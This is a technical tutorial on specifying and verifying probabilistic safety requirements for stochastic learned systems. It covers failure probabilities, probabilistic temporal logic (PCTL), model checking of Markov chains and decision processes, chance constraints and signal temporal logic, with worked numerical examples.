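# Probabilistic and Risk-Bounded Specifications for Stochastic Learned Systems

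## What a probabilistic requirement has to say

A probabilistic specification is a requirement that limits the probability of an unwanted event instead of ruling it out. Engineers write such requirements for systems whose behaviour depends partly on chance, such as communication protocols that lose messages or robots with noisy sensors. In a stochastic learned system, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, the rule for choosing actions also comes from training on data. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the first algorithms for checking probabilistic requirements against a model to the 1980s. Early work dealt with conditions that had to hold with probability one or zero. Later work allowed probabilities in between, so a designer could require, for instance, that the chance of a network intrusion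 be at most 0.0001%.

### Why "never fails" fits badly

If a specification requires that a dangerous event never happen, a stochastic learned system usually either cannot meet the requirement or cannot be shown to meet it.

The usual model of sensor noise or wind is a normal distribution, which puts no upper limit on the size of a single disturbance, so the model always allows a gust large enough to push the system out of bounds. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023), a paper in control theory, notes that keeping such a system bounded for all time is often impossible, and that researchers therefore state probabilities over a finite number of steps. If a designer cuts the distribution off at some maximum, it makes sense to require that the system never leave its bounds, but only as long as real disturbances stay below that maximum.

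Many learned systems add randomness of their own. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. If the harmful answer has any nonzero probability, enough draws will produce it.

Designers know the environment mostly from data, and Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision-making under uncertainty* that probabilities estimated from data carry statistical error. A clean record proves less than it seems to, because a system that fails on average once in two thousand trials will get through a thousand trials without a failure about 60% of the time.

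### Runs, Markov chains and policies

Assigning a probability to an event requires knowing the possible outcomes and how probable they are. Here, each outcome is a run, the sequence of states a system passes through from its start. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its moves. In a Markov decision process (MDP), those probabilities also depend on an action chosen at each step. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In a learned system, the trained network is the policy.

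A worked example by Kwiatkowska and Parker has four states, here called start, detour, goal and trap. At the start, the system can take a direct or a cautious action. The direct action leads to the goal with probability 0.5, to the trap with probability 0.25, and back to the start with probability 0.25. The cautious action always leads to the detour. From the detour, the system moves to the goal with probability 0.4, stays put with probability 0.5, and returns to the start with probability 0.1. The system never leaves the goal or the trap once it gets there.

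Once a policy fixes every choice, the MDP becomes a Markov chain and events have probabilities. Under the policy "always direct", the system can fall into the trap at once (probability 1/4), after one wait (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), after two (1/64), and so on, for a total probability of 1/3. Under the policy "always cautious", it reaches the goal with probability 1, although the chain allows a run that stays at the detour forever. That run has probability zero but is still possible, so "with probability one" is a weaker requirement than "on every run".

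### Always, eventually, until

Most requirements concern a whole run rather than a single state, and linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for expressing them. "Always" means that a condition holds now and at every later step. "Eventually" means that it holds now or at some later step. "Until" means that one condition holds at every step until a second becomes true, and that the second does become true at some point. A robot told to stay out of a room until the meeting ends therefore violates the formula if the meeting never ends, which the person who wrote the requirement may not expect.

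*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates "always" and "eventually" with a robot in an office building. The robot must visit each of two offices again and again ("always eventually"), never enter the conference room while people are using it ("always not"), and visit the break-room at some time ("eventually"). One step into the occupied conference room proves that the robot has failed, but no finite recording can show that it will never visit the break-room, so a requirement meant for testing usually puts a deadline on "eventually".

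An LTL formula divides runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The probability of violation, which is not part of the formula, is the total probability of the violating runs. A PCTL formula includes both the temporal condition and the limit on its probability.

### The five parts

Suppose the maker of the office robot announces that "the system is 99.9% safe". So far this is neither true nor false.

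A probabilistic requirement must define the forbidden event. If the event is a robot entering an occupied conference room, for example, the definition must settle whether one wheel over the doorstep counts. The requirement must also state the unit of exposure, which may be a control step, an hour, a working day or the life of the machine. The failure probability is the probability that the forbidden event occurs within one such unit. This probability also depends on the situations the robot encounters. If a building holds fewer meetings in August than in November, a robot with the same policy will intrude less often in August. The requirement must therefore specify a reference distribution, which is the distribution over situations to which the failure probability applies.

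A probabilistic requirement must specify both a threshold and the quantity it limits, because a figure like 99.9% is ambiguous. It could mean that the failure probability is at most ε = 0.001, or that the robot spends 99.9% of its time outside the forbidden room, which still allows it to enter for one step in every thousand. A maker who cares how bad the intrusions are would instead limit a risk measure such as CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes.

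The requirement also needs a confidence level, which sets a limit δ on the chance that the evidence is misleading. One failure in a thousand trials and a hundred failures in a hundred thousand both give a 99.9% success rate, but a much worse robot could easily get that result by chance in the smaller test.

Here are two ways of completing the sentence.

| Part | Weak completion | Strong completion |
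|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event | Robot enters the occupied conference room | Robot enters the occupied conference room |
| Unit of exposure | One control step | One working day of 1,000 steps |
| Reference distribution | Simulated days with last August's meetings | Ordinary weekdays in the building where the robot works |
| Threshold | Failure probability at most 0.001 | Failure probability at most 0.001 |
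| Confidence | None given; one failure in 1,000 simulated steps | Test procedure errs with probability at most 1% |

Both are fair readings of "99.9% safe". If failures at each step are independent, a robot that barely meets the weak reading would interrupt a meeting on about 63% of working days. To meet the strong reading, it could fail on at most about one step in a million.

Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives the language model Claude Opus 4.1 an overall harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points. The rate is measured per reply, on English-language test requests that clearly violate the company's usage policy. Few ordinary users send such requests, so the result does not imply that 1.24% of ordinary conversations end in harm. Nor does it imply that a determined attacker fails 98.76% of the time, since an attacker can try again. The rate also varied with the model's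 settings, from 98.45% in the standard mode to 99.06% when the model reasoned at length before answering. For a later model, Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions placed before the conversation on its own website improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with access through the programming interface without them. A failure probability therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration.

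### Converting between units of exposure

Suppose that each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. The system survives one step with probability 1 − p, two steps with probability (1 − p)², and H steps with probability (1 − p)^H. The failure probability over H steps is then

1 − (1 − p)^H.

With p = 1% and H = 20, the chance of at least one failure is about 18%. At 69 steps, the chance of no failure drops just below one half.

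A designer who starts with a limit ε on the probability that the whole run fails can solve the formula for p to get p ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/H), which is close to ε/H when ε is small. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this method to certify controllers over a fixed number of steps. The bound holds as long as the next step fails with probability at most p from every safe state, whatever happened earlier, so the steps need not be independent.

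The formula also rules out "always safe" over an unlimited run if the failure probability per step stays above some positive constant, however small. In that case (1 − p)^H shrinks towards zero as H grows, and the system eventually fails with probability one. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives the example of a number that starts within 0.25 of zero, changes at every step by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.1, and is safe between −1 and 1. The paper certifies a probability of at least 0.8275 that the number stays safe for ten steps. Even from the centre, a jump of more than ten standard deviations would take it out of the safe range in one step. Such a jump is extremely unlikely, but its probability is fixed and positive, so the probability of staying safe over an unlimited run is zero.

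The exception is a system whose safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once it enters. A requirement over all time is meaningful for such a system, and *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives a complete example. From the certified starting states, the system must remain safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, and the procedure that issues the certificate must be right with confidence at least 1 − δ.

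All this assumes that p limits the failure probability at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If a tester knows only that each step fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability of at least one failure over H steps can range from p, when the same runs fail at every step, to Hp, when no run fails more than once. With p = 1% and H = 20, it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

Agents built on language models give reason to take the point seriously. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and surfaced much later. In 72% of the runs the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents mostly ignored it. Here one mistake spoils many later steps, which is nothing like a fresh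 draw at each. (A sample of failed runs cannot, of course, show how often runs fail.)

It is harder to tell whether the formula's estimates are too high or too low. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 agent runs and concluded that success falls faster than independence predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula gives 33%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas the formula gives about 34%. This comparison is rough, because averaging the models before taking the fourth power understates the prediction, but it hardly supports a general rule of faster decline.

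Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He now thinks the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves used in this debate cannot establish which view is right. Even if the failure rate is constant within each task, agents tend to fail early on the harder tasks, so the runs that remain are mostly on easier ones and the pooled rate appears to fall. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations, but only under further assumptions, including that the runs are independent given the task. For a requirement stated per session, it is safer to count failed sessions and treat any figure converted from steps as a planning estimate.

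### Chance and ignorance

A mixture like Zhao's of hard and easy tasks can also arise from an engineer's uncertainty about a single system. Suppose a robot's sensor is either sound, with no failures, or defective, with a 2% failure probability per step, and the engineer thinks the two equally likely. Given what the engineer knows, the probability of failure within 200 steps is about 49%, half of the 98% for a defective sensor. Putting the average rate of 1% per step into the formula instead gives about 87%, which is wrong. If fifty robots have sensors from the same batch, so that all are sound or all are defective, then either none or nearly all of the robots will fail, rather than about half.

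Researchers call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty and ignorance about the world epistemic uncertainty. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator with the same force many times, the car reaches slightly different speeds for reasons too complex to trace, and this variation is aleatory. Uncertainty about the car's mass, known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, is epistemic because weighing the car would remove it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, tie the distinction to the modeller: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. On this view, whether the conference room is occupied is aleatory for a robot that cannot read the booking calendar but epistemic for the designer who could connect it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also warn that ignorance can make random events dependent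 on one another, as the doubtful sensor does, and that an analyst who treats the ignorance as chance may miss this dependence.

A precise failure probability can also be less reliable than it looks when its inputs are poorly known. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both normally distributed. The structure fails when the load exceeds the strength, which has probability 0.002673. If the mean strength is actually 45, an error that a modest set of measurements could easily miss, the same formula gives about 0.010, nearly four times as much.

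Li and colleagues advise engineers to model chance and ignorance separately, and a probabilistic requirement also handles them separately. The threshold ε covers chance, since even a perfectly understood system will sometimes fail. To account for ignorance, the requirement can include a confidence level or specify that the bound must hold for every model consistent with the data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the second approach for models learned from finite data. It replaces each transition probability with an interval and assumes that an adversary picks the values inside.

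## Stating requirements in probabilistic temporal logic

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994. A PCTL formula can specify the forbidden event, the threshold and, if it counts steps, the unit of exposure, but not a confidence level. The probabilities come from the model that an engineer checks the formula against, so the engineer has to build the reference distribution into that model.

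### State formulas and path formulas

A PCTL state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of a run. In the grammar given by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a state formula has one of these forms:

- "true", or a label such as "fail", which holds in every state that carries the label;
- "not φ" or "φ and χ", where φ and χ are state formulas;
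- P≥p [ψ], where ψ is a path formula and p is a number from 0 to 1. The signs >, ≤ and < may replace ≥.

A path formula has one of these forms:

- "next φ": φ holds after one step;
- "φ until χ": "until" has the same meaning as in LTL;
- "φ until≤k χ": the same, but χ must hold within k steps.

A state satisfies P≥p [ψ] if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. Path formulas may appear only directly inside P, so a complete PCTL requirement is always a claim about a state, usually the initial one.

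"Eventually χ" is short for "true until χ". "Always φ" must be defined indirectly, because the grammar does not allow "not" in front of a path formula. A run satisfies "always φ" unless it eventually violates φ, so an engineer can write P≥0.99 [always φ] as P≤0.01 [eventually not φ]. Similarly, a limit ε on the failure probability over H steps becomes P≤ε [eventually≤H failure].

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give the example "send implies P≥0.95 [eventually≤10 deliver]", which means that if the system sends a message, it delivers the message within ten steps with probability at least 0.95. This formula applies to a single state. To require it at every step of a run, the engineer must wrap it in another operator, P≥1 [always ...].

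A small change to a formula can change whether a system satisfies it. In a simple protocol from the same lectures, the system spends one step starting up and then tries to send a message. Each try succeeds with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01 and waits a step with probability 0.01. From the "try" state, the probability of success within two steps is 0.9898. From the initial state it is exactly 0.98, because starting up uses one of the two steps. The initial state therefore satisfies the requirement if the bound is "≥ 0.98" but violates it if the bound is "> 0.98".

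Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, allows any interval of probabilities as a threshold, including a single number. He uses this to specify a program that imitates a six-sided die by tossing a coin. The specification joins six formulas with "and", each requiring that the program eventually produce a different face with probability exactly 1/6.

### Thresholds inside thresholds

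Since P≥p [ψ] is a state formula, it can appear inside another P. Suppose a designer accepts that a robot will sometimes get into difficulty, but wants it to stay out of situations that it would probably not get out of. The requirement could be: with probability at least 0.99, never reach a state from which recovery is less likely than 0.9. In PCTL this is

P≥0.99 [always P≥0.9 [eventually recovered]].

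The inner formula separates states from which recovery has probability at least 0.9 from states where recovery is less likely. The outer formula limits the probability of ever entering a state in the second group.

Suppose the robot meets an easy problem with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.05. It always recovers from the easy problem. It recovers from the hard one with probability 0.8 and otherwise remains stranded. Overall, it recovers with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, which satisfies the simpler requirement P≥0.99 [eventually recovered]. But the nested requirement fails, because 5% of runs enter a state from which the robot recovers with probability only 0.8. If the designer raises that probability to 0.92, the hard problem no longer counts as a bad state. Only the stranded state does, and the robot enters it with probability 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, so the nested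 requirement holds.

With no deadline, the nested requirement is at least as strong as the simpler one. In a finite Markov chain, a run that never recovers will, with probability one, end up in states from which recovery is impossible, and those states violate the inner formula. The nested requirement can be weaker if the inner formula includes a deadline. If the robot has to recover within ten steps with probability at least 0.9, it can miss the deadline one time in ten without ever entering a state that violates the inner formula.

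### What PCTL cannot express

An LTL formula with a single probability threshold can combine several conditions on the same run. Suppose the office robot must visit both offices on at least 90% of days. PCTL can require P≥0.9 [eventually office 1] and P≥0.9 [eventually office 2]. A robot that visits both offices on 80% of days, only the first on 10% and only the second on 10% satisfies both formulas but doesn't meet the requirement. The LTL formula "eventually office 1 and eventually office 2" has probability 0.8 here, so the robot fails a threshold of 0.9 on that formula, as it should. To stay within PCTL, an engineer can add a record of the offices visited to each state, which is in effect what programs that check LTL formulas do when they combine the chain with an automaton.

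An LTL threshold cannot express the robot's recovery requirement, because the probability of recovering from a state depends on all the ways the run could continue from there, and a single run contains only one of them. The logic PCTL* allows both arbitrary LTL conditions inside P and thresholds nested inside other thresholds.

The extra freedom makes checking slower. According to *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), checking time grows linearly with formula length for PCTL, while the bound for PCTL* on a Markov chain is exponential. Kwiatkowska and Parker give a doubly exponential bound for the usual LTL method, which better algorithms reduce to a single exponential. Since most requirements are short, the size of the model usually matters more.

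PCTL counts steps, and a step has no fixed duration. Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) is a similar language for continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system stays in each state for a random, exponentially distributed time. If a server's repairs take 30 seconds on average, the probability that it is running again within a minute is 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.865, and CSL can set a threshold on that probability. CSL also has an operator for the long-run share of time that a system spends in given states. If the same server runs for a day on average between breakdowns, it is up about 99.97% of the time. This operator can express "99.9% safe" in the sense that the office robot spends 99.9% of its time outside the forbidden room.

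Reward operators limit an expected amount instead of a probability. The engineer assigns a number to each state or transition, such as the energy it uses or the messages it loses. Kwiatkowska and Parker write "the expected time to termination is at most 5" as R≤5 [eventually end]. Other forms limit the expected total over the first k steps, such as messages lost in the first ten, or the expected value at step k, such as the length of a queue. In the "eventually" form, a run that never reaches its target has an infinite total, so the expectation is infinite if such runs have positive probability.

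### Checking a formula against a Markov chain

Model checking is the automatic comparison of a formula with a model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker explain it with the message protocol, which has the states start, try, fail and success. After a failure, the protocol goes back to the start. The formula is

(not fail and try) implies P>0.95 [not fail until success].

It means that whenever the system is trying, it has a better than 95% chance of succeeding without a failure first.

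The program starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards, listing the states where each part holds. "Fail" holds in one state and "not fail" in the other three. "Not fail and try" holds only in the try state.

To evaluate the P operator, the program first finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1. This takes only a graph search, since it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. The search works backwards from success through states not labelled "fail", reaching try and then start. It never reaches fail, so fail gets probability 0. Start and try can both lead to fail, so only success has probability 1.

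For the remaining states the program writes one equation each, setting a state's probability equal to the average of its successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities:

x(start) = x(try)

x(try) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × x(try)

The solution is 98/99, or about 0.9899, for both. The program compares each probability with 0.95, and the P formula holds in start, try and success. The complete formula holds in all four states because the condition before "implies" is true only in try, where the P formula also holds.

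Katoen lists several reasons for starting with the graph search. Without it, the equations may have many solutions. A state that loops back to itself forever gives the equation x = x, which every number satisfies, whereas the search assigns the state the correct value, 0. The search also avoids rounding errors and sometimes makes solving the equations unnecessary. In the message protocol, each failure leads to a new attempt, so the search alone shows that "eventually success" has probability 1 from every state.

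Step-bounded formulas don't require solving equations either. For "eventually≤k success", the program gives success the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then replaces the value of every state except success with the weighted average of its successors' values, and does this k times.

PRISM, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker helped to develop, and Storm, a later program from RWTH Aachen University, carry out these steps automatically for a model and formula that the user enters. The user can leave out the threshold and write P=? [ψ] to get the probability itself, which the program computes anyway.

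### Every policy or the best one

In an MDP, the probability of an event depends on the policy, so a requirement must specify which policies have to meet it. A later lecture in Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking* uses the standard convention that P≥p [ψ] holds in a state only if ψ has probability at least p under every policy. A model checker therefore computes the minimum probability over all policies for an "at least" requirement and the maximum for an "at most" requirement.

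This convention suits choices that the designer does not control. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give as examples the behaviour of an unknown environment and the order in which parallel components act. If the controller makes the choices, the designer needs only one good policy. PCTL can express this with a negation. On an MDP, "not P<0.99 [eventually success]" means that not every policy has a success probability below 0.99, so at least one policy reaches it. On a Markov chain, the same formula is equivalent to P≥0.99 [eventually success].

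Training a network fixes the controller's policy, so any choices left in the model belong to the environment, and the requirement should cover all of them. Before training, the controller and the environment may both have choices. The minimum and maximum probabilities of success over all these choices don't show how well the controller can do against the worst-case environment. Calculating that requires a stochastic game, a model in which the controller's choices maximize the probability of success and the environment's choices minimize it.

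Requiring a property of every policy can also be too strict. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe a version of the message protocol in which the system chooses at each try between sending and waiting. A policy can wait forever, so the minimum probability of success is zero. The minimum rises to one if the requirement covers only fair policies, which take every available action infinitely often in any state the system visits infinitely often.

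### A fast action and a slow action

A system in the state "try" can take a fast or a slow action. The fast action succeeds with probability 0.98, fails permanently with probability 0.01 and returns the system to "try" with probability 0.01. The slow action succeeds with probability 0.60 and otherwise returns the system to "try". Each attempt takes one step.

If the system always uses the fast action, its probability x of eventual success satisfies x = 0.98 + 0.01x, so x = 98/99, or about 0.9899. For the slow action, the equation is x = 0.60 + 0.40x, so x = 1. The probability of success within two attempts is 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898 for the fast action and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84 for the slow one.

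A designer who wants the system to succeed reliably might write either of these requirements:

P≥0.99 [eventually success]

P≥0.98 [eventually≤2 success]

If the system must use the same action throughout, neither action meets both requirements. The fast action meets the two-attempt requirement, but its probability of eventual success is about 0.0001 below the threshold. The slow action easily meets the threshold for eventual success, but its probability of success within two attempts is far below 0.98.

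A policy that mixes the actions can satisfy both requirements. If the system uses the slow action first and the fast one after that, it succeeds within two attempts with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.992.

| Policy | Success within two attempts | Eventual success | Expected attempts until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.9898 | 0.9899 | Infinite |
| Always slow | 0.84 | 1 | 1.67 |
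| Slow once, then fast | 0.992 | 0.996 | Infinite |

The last column shows how a reward operator can mislead. Always using the fast action takes about one attempt in nearly every run, but about 1% of runs fail permanently, which makes the average infinite.

A program can find the best and worst policies by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. For the maximum probability of eventual success, it looks for the smallest x that is at least as large as the value of each action:

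x ≥ 0.98 + 0.01x and x ≥ 0.60 + 0.40x.

The constraint for the fast action requires x ≥ 98/99 and the one for the slow action x ≥ 1, so the maximum is 1. For the minimum, the program reverses both inequalities and maximizes x, which gives 98/99. The requirement of eventual success with probability at least 0.99 therefore fails if every policy must meet it, but holds if only the best policy must.

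Value iteration reaches the same answers by working up from zero remaining attempts, where the probability of success is 0. With one attempt left, the fast action is best and succeeds with probability 0.98. With two left, starting with the fast action gives 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898 and starting with the slow action gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.992, so the slow action is better. With three left, the slow action is again the better start and gives 0.9968. The best value approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. To find the minimum probability, the program picks the smaller value at each stage.

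The best policy for a fixed number of attempts is thus to use the slow action until the last attempt and then switch to the fast one, so the system must track how many attempts remain. Without a step limit, it doesn't need to. Forejt and colleagues point out that some policy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the maximum probability of reaching a target, and another such policy achieves the minimum.

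### The costs of model checking

The number of states grows quickly as a model gets more detailed. Two components with three states each have nine joint states, and twenty such components have about 3.5 billion. Forejt and colleagues report running times for models of up to 1.87 million states on a machine with 8 GB of memory. Value iteration took 16.6 seconds on the largest model. It took 369 seconds on a model of a protocol for reaching agreement between processes, which had less than a tenth as many states, because the values needed over 70,000 iterations to converge. Linear programming gives exact answers, but it could not handle models of this size.

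Value iteration is fast but inexact. Programs usually stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold from one round to the next, but the values may still differ from the true ones by more than that threshold. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, the program stops when changes fall below 0.001 and reports a maximum success probability of 0.74849, when the true value is 0.75. If a designer required that some policy reach 0.749, the program would wrongly report that none does.

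The error can be far larger in a system that changes slowly. Suppose a machine breaks down permanently with probability 0.0001 at each step, shuts down safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise carries on. It eventually breaks down with probability 0.5. In the first round the computed probability rises from 0 to 0.0001, a change smaller than 0.001, so the program stops and reports 0.0001. Value iteration starts from zero and increases, so stopping early always gives too low a figure. This error is cautious for a probability of success, but for a probability of failure it makes the system look safer than it is. Interval iteration, which PRISM and Storm offer, avoids this by computing a second set of values that decreases from above and stopping only when the two sets are close together.

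Nested thresholds can magnify a small numerical error. Suppose the robot recovers from the hard problem with probability 0.9005. The nested requirement then holds, with an outer probability of about 0.995. If the program computes 0.8995 instead, it counts the hard problem as a bad state, calculates an outer probability of 0.95, and wrongly reports that the requirement fails.

An engineer may also want to know, before building anything, whether a PCTL requirement contradicts itself, meaning that no Markov chain satisfies it. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every formula, even if only finite chains count. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) strengthens the result for chains in general to "highly undecidable", which means that even a machine that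 could decide whether any ordinary program halts could not solve the problem. An algorithm can still check a formula against a given finite model, so an engineer can show that a requirement is consistent by finding one such model that satisfies it.

The most serious problem for learned systems is that model checking needs a model. A neural network that steers a car from camera images has no table of transition probabilities, so engineers have to build a simplified model of the network and its surroundings together. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 10^47 possible states. Even where a small model exists, its probabilities may be estimates, which engineers can replace with intervals. If the fast action actually fails with probability 0.02 and succeeds with probability 0.97, a system that always uses it succeeds within two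 attempts with probability 0.9797 and misses both requirements. Using the slow action first and then the fast one still meets both, with probabilities of 0.988 and about 0.992.

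## Chance constraints and probabilistic signal temporal logic

PCTL needs a model with discrete states, but the height of a drone or the distance between two cars varies continuously. Engineers usually describe such quantities with equations of motion plus random noise. They state the requirement as a chance constraint, a condition on the quantity that must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints into operations research in 1959. A chance constraint usually concerns fixed moments, so it is awkward for expressing requirements like "reach the dock within a minute and stay there for ten seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such requirements easily, and researchers have combined it with chance constraints in several ways.

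### From a probability to a safety margin

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor with a wall one metre to the right of the centre line. The planner chooses a distance m from the centre line, and the robot's actual distance varies around m with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The robot must stay clear of the wall with probability at least 0.99. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations with probability 1%, so the requirement is equivalent to

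m + 2.33 × 0.1 ≤ 1.

The planner must keep m at or below 0.767 m. This condition contains no random quantity, so an ordinary optimisation program can handle it.

The same step works in several dimensions. Let the position x have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and let the constraint be aᵀx ≤ b. Then P(aᵀx ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε holds exactly when

aᵀm + z √(aᵀΣa) ≤ b,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The square root is the standard deviation of the position in the direction of the wall. If ε is below one half, z is positive, and with a suitable choice of control variables the constraint is convex. A solver can then find the best plan without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours.

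The figure of 2.33 assumes a normal distribution. A designer who knew only the mean and variance would need a margin of 9.95 standard deviations for the same 1%, by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with finite variance.

### Individual and joint constraints

An individual chance constraint limits the probability of breaking one condition at one time. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of breaking any of the conditions at any time in the period. In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) consider joint constraints more natural for most applications. The owner of the corridor robot, for instance, wants to know whether it will hit the wall at all during a 20-step trip.

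A joint constraint does not translate directly into one margin, because its probability depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related. A planner can therefore replace the joint constraint with 20 individual ones whose failure probabilities, ε₁ to ε₂₀, add up to at most ε, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) does.

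If the planner divides a budget of 1% equally over 20 steps, each step gets 0.05%. The margin grows from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations, so the robot must plan to stay within 0.671 m of the centre line, about 10 cm further from the wall than before.

Nearly all of this extra distance is necessary if the errors are independent from step to step, because the exact allowance is then 0.0502% per step, barely more than Boole's inequality gives. But if a badly calibrated camera shifts the robot sideways for a whole trip, the same trips fail at every step. Each step could then have the full 1% allowance, and 2.33 standard deviations would be enough.

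Another approach is to find a region, usually an ellipsoid, that contains the whole trajectory with probability 1 − ε, and keep that region inside the safe set. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) notes that this is in general more conservative than Boole's inequality. In the corridor, a 99% ellipsoid for 20 distances needs a margin of 6.13 standard deviations at each step. The ellipsoid also excludes trajectories that deviate to the left, where there may be no wall.

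### Spending the risk where it helps

The risk budget need not be divided equally. *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) presents a planner that optimises the division of risk along with the controls. Ono and Williams tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle and reported large improvements over earlier methods in both computing time and plan quality.

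Suppose the corridor is wide except at a doorway, which the robot passes during two of its 20 steps. The planner can allocate a risk of 0.001% to each of the other 18 steps. That requires a margin of 4.26 standard deviations, which is easy to maintain in the wide part. Each doorway step then gets 0.491%, and the margin there falls from 3.29 to 2.58 standard deviations.

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras find the shares automatically, with a method that Ono and Williams developed. The program starts with equal shares and computes the controller that minimizes the objective. It then calculates the actual risk of violating each constraint. If that risk is below the constraint's share, the program lowers the share part of the way towards it. The program divides the freed risk equally among the constraints that use their whole share, and computes a new controller. Because these constraints are now looser,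 the old controller is still allowed, so the objective cannot rise. The program stops when the objective hardly changes.

In their main example, a 300 kg spacecraft approaches another over 15 four-second steps and must stay within the other's line of sight, with a total failure probability of at most 3%. The controller's total failure probability was only 1.23% with equal shares and 2.998% with optimised shares. Two earlier controllers that also used equal shares had failure probabilities of 1.13% and 0.1%. The practical gain was modest in this example. The optimised controller let the spacecraft's final position vary a little more, and its cost-function value was only slightly lower.

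Pilipovsky and Tsiotras describe these figures as joint probabilities. A joint probability so close to 3% would mean that hardly any runs break more than one constraint, which is odd for a spacecraft that flies near the same boundaries for most of the approach. The figures may instead be sums of the separate risks, and the joint probabilities would then be even lower.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

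Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring continuous signals. Its smallest formulas are predicates of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the signal's current value. "The drone is below 1.5 m", for example, is 1.5 − height ≥ 0. Larger formulas use "and", "or" and temporal operators with time intervals:

- "always[a,b] φ" holds at time t if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b;
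- "eventually[a,b] φ" holds if φ holds at some time in that interval;
- "φ until[a,b] χ" holds if χ holds at some time in the interval and φ holds up to then.

Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, give the example of an underwater robot that must reach an inspection target within 60 seconds and hover there for ten. In STL this is

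eventually[0,60] always[0,10] (at target).

STL also gives each formula a robustness, a number that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. For a predicate, it is the value of h. For "and", it is the smaller of the two parts' robustness values, and for "or", the larger. For "always", it is the smallest value over the interval, and for "eventually", the largest. For "φ until χ", we consider each time at which χ might hold, take the smaller of χ's robustness then and φ's lowest robustness before then, and keep the largest result.

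Suppose a drone flies at heights of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.3 m. It must always stay below 1.5 m. Its margins are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 m, and the robustness of this condition is the smallest of them, 0.1 m. The drone must also rise above 1.35 m at some point. The margins for this condition are −0.15, 0.05 and −0.05 m, and its robustness is the largest of them, 0.05 m. The robustness of the two conditions together is the smaller of the two values, 0.05 m, so the drone still satisfies both if every height is off by less than 5 cm.

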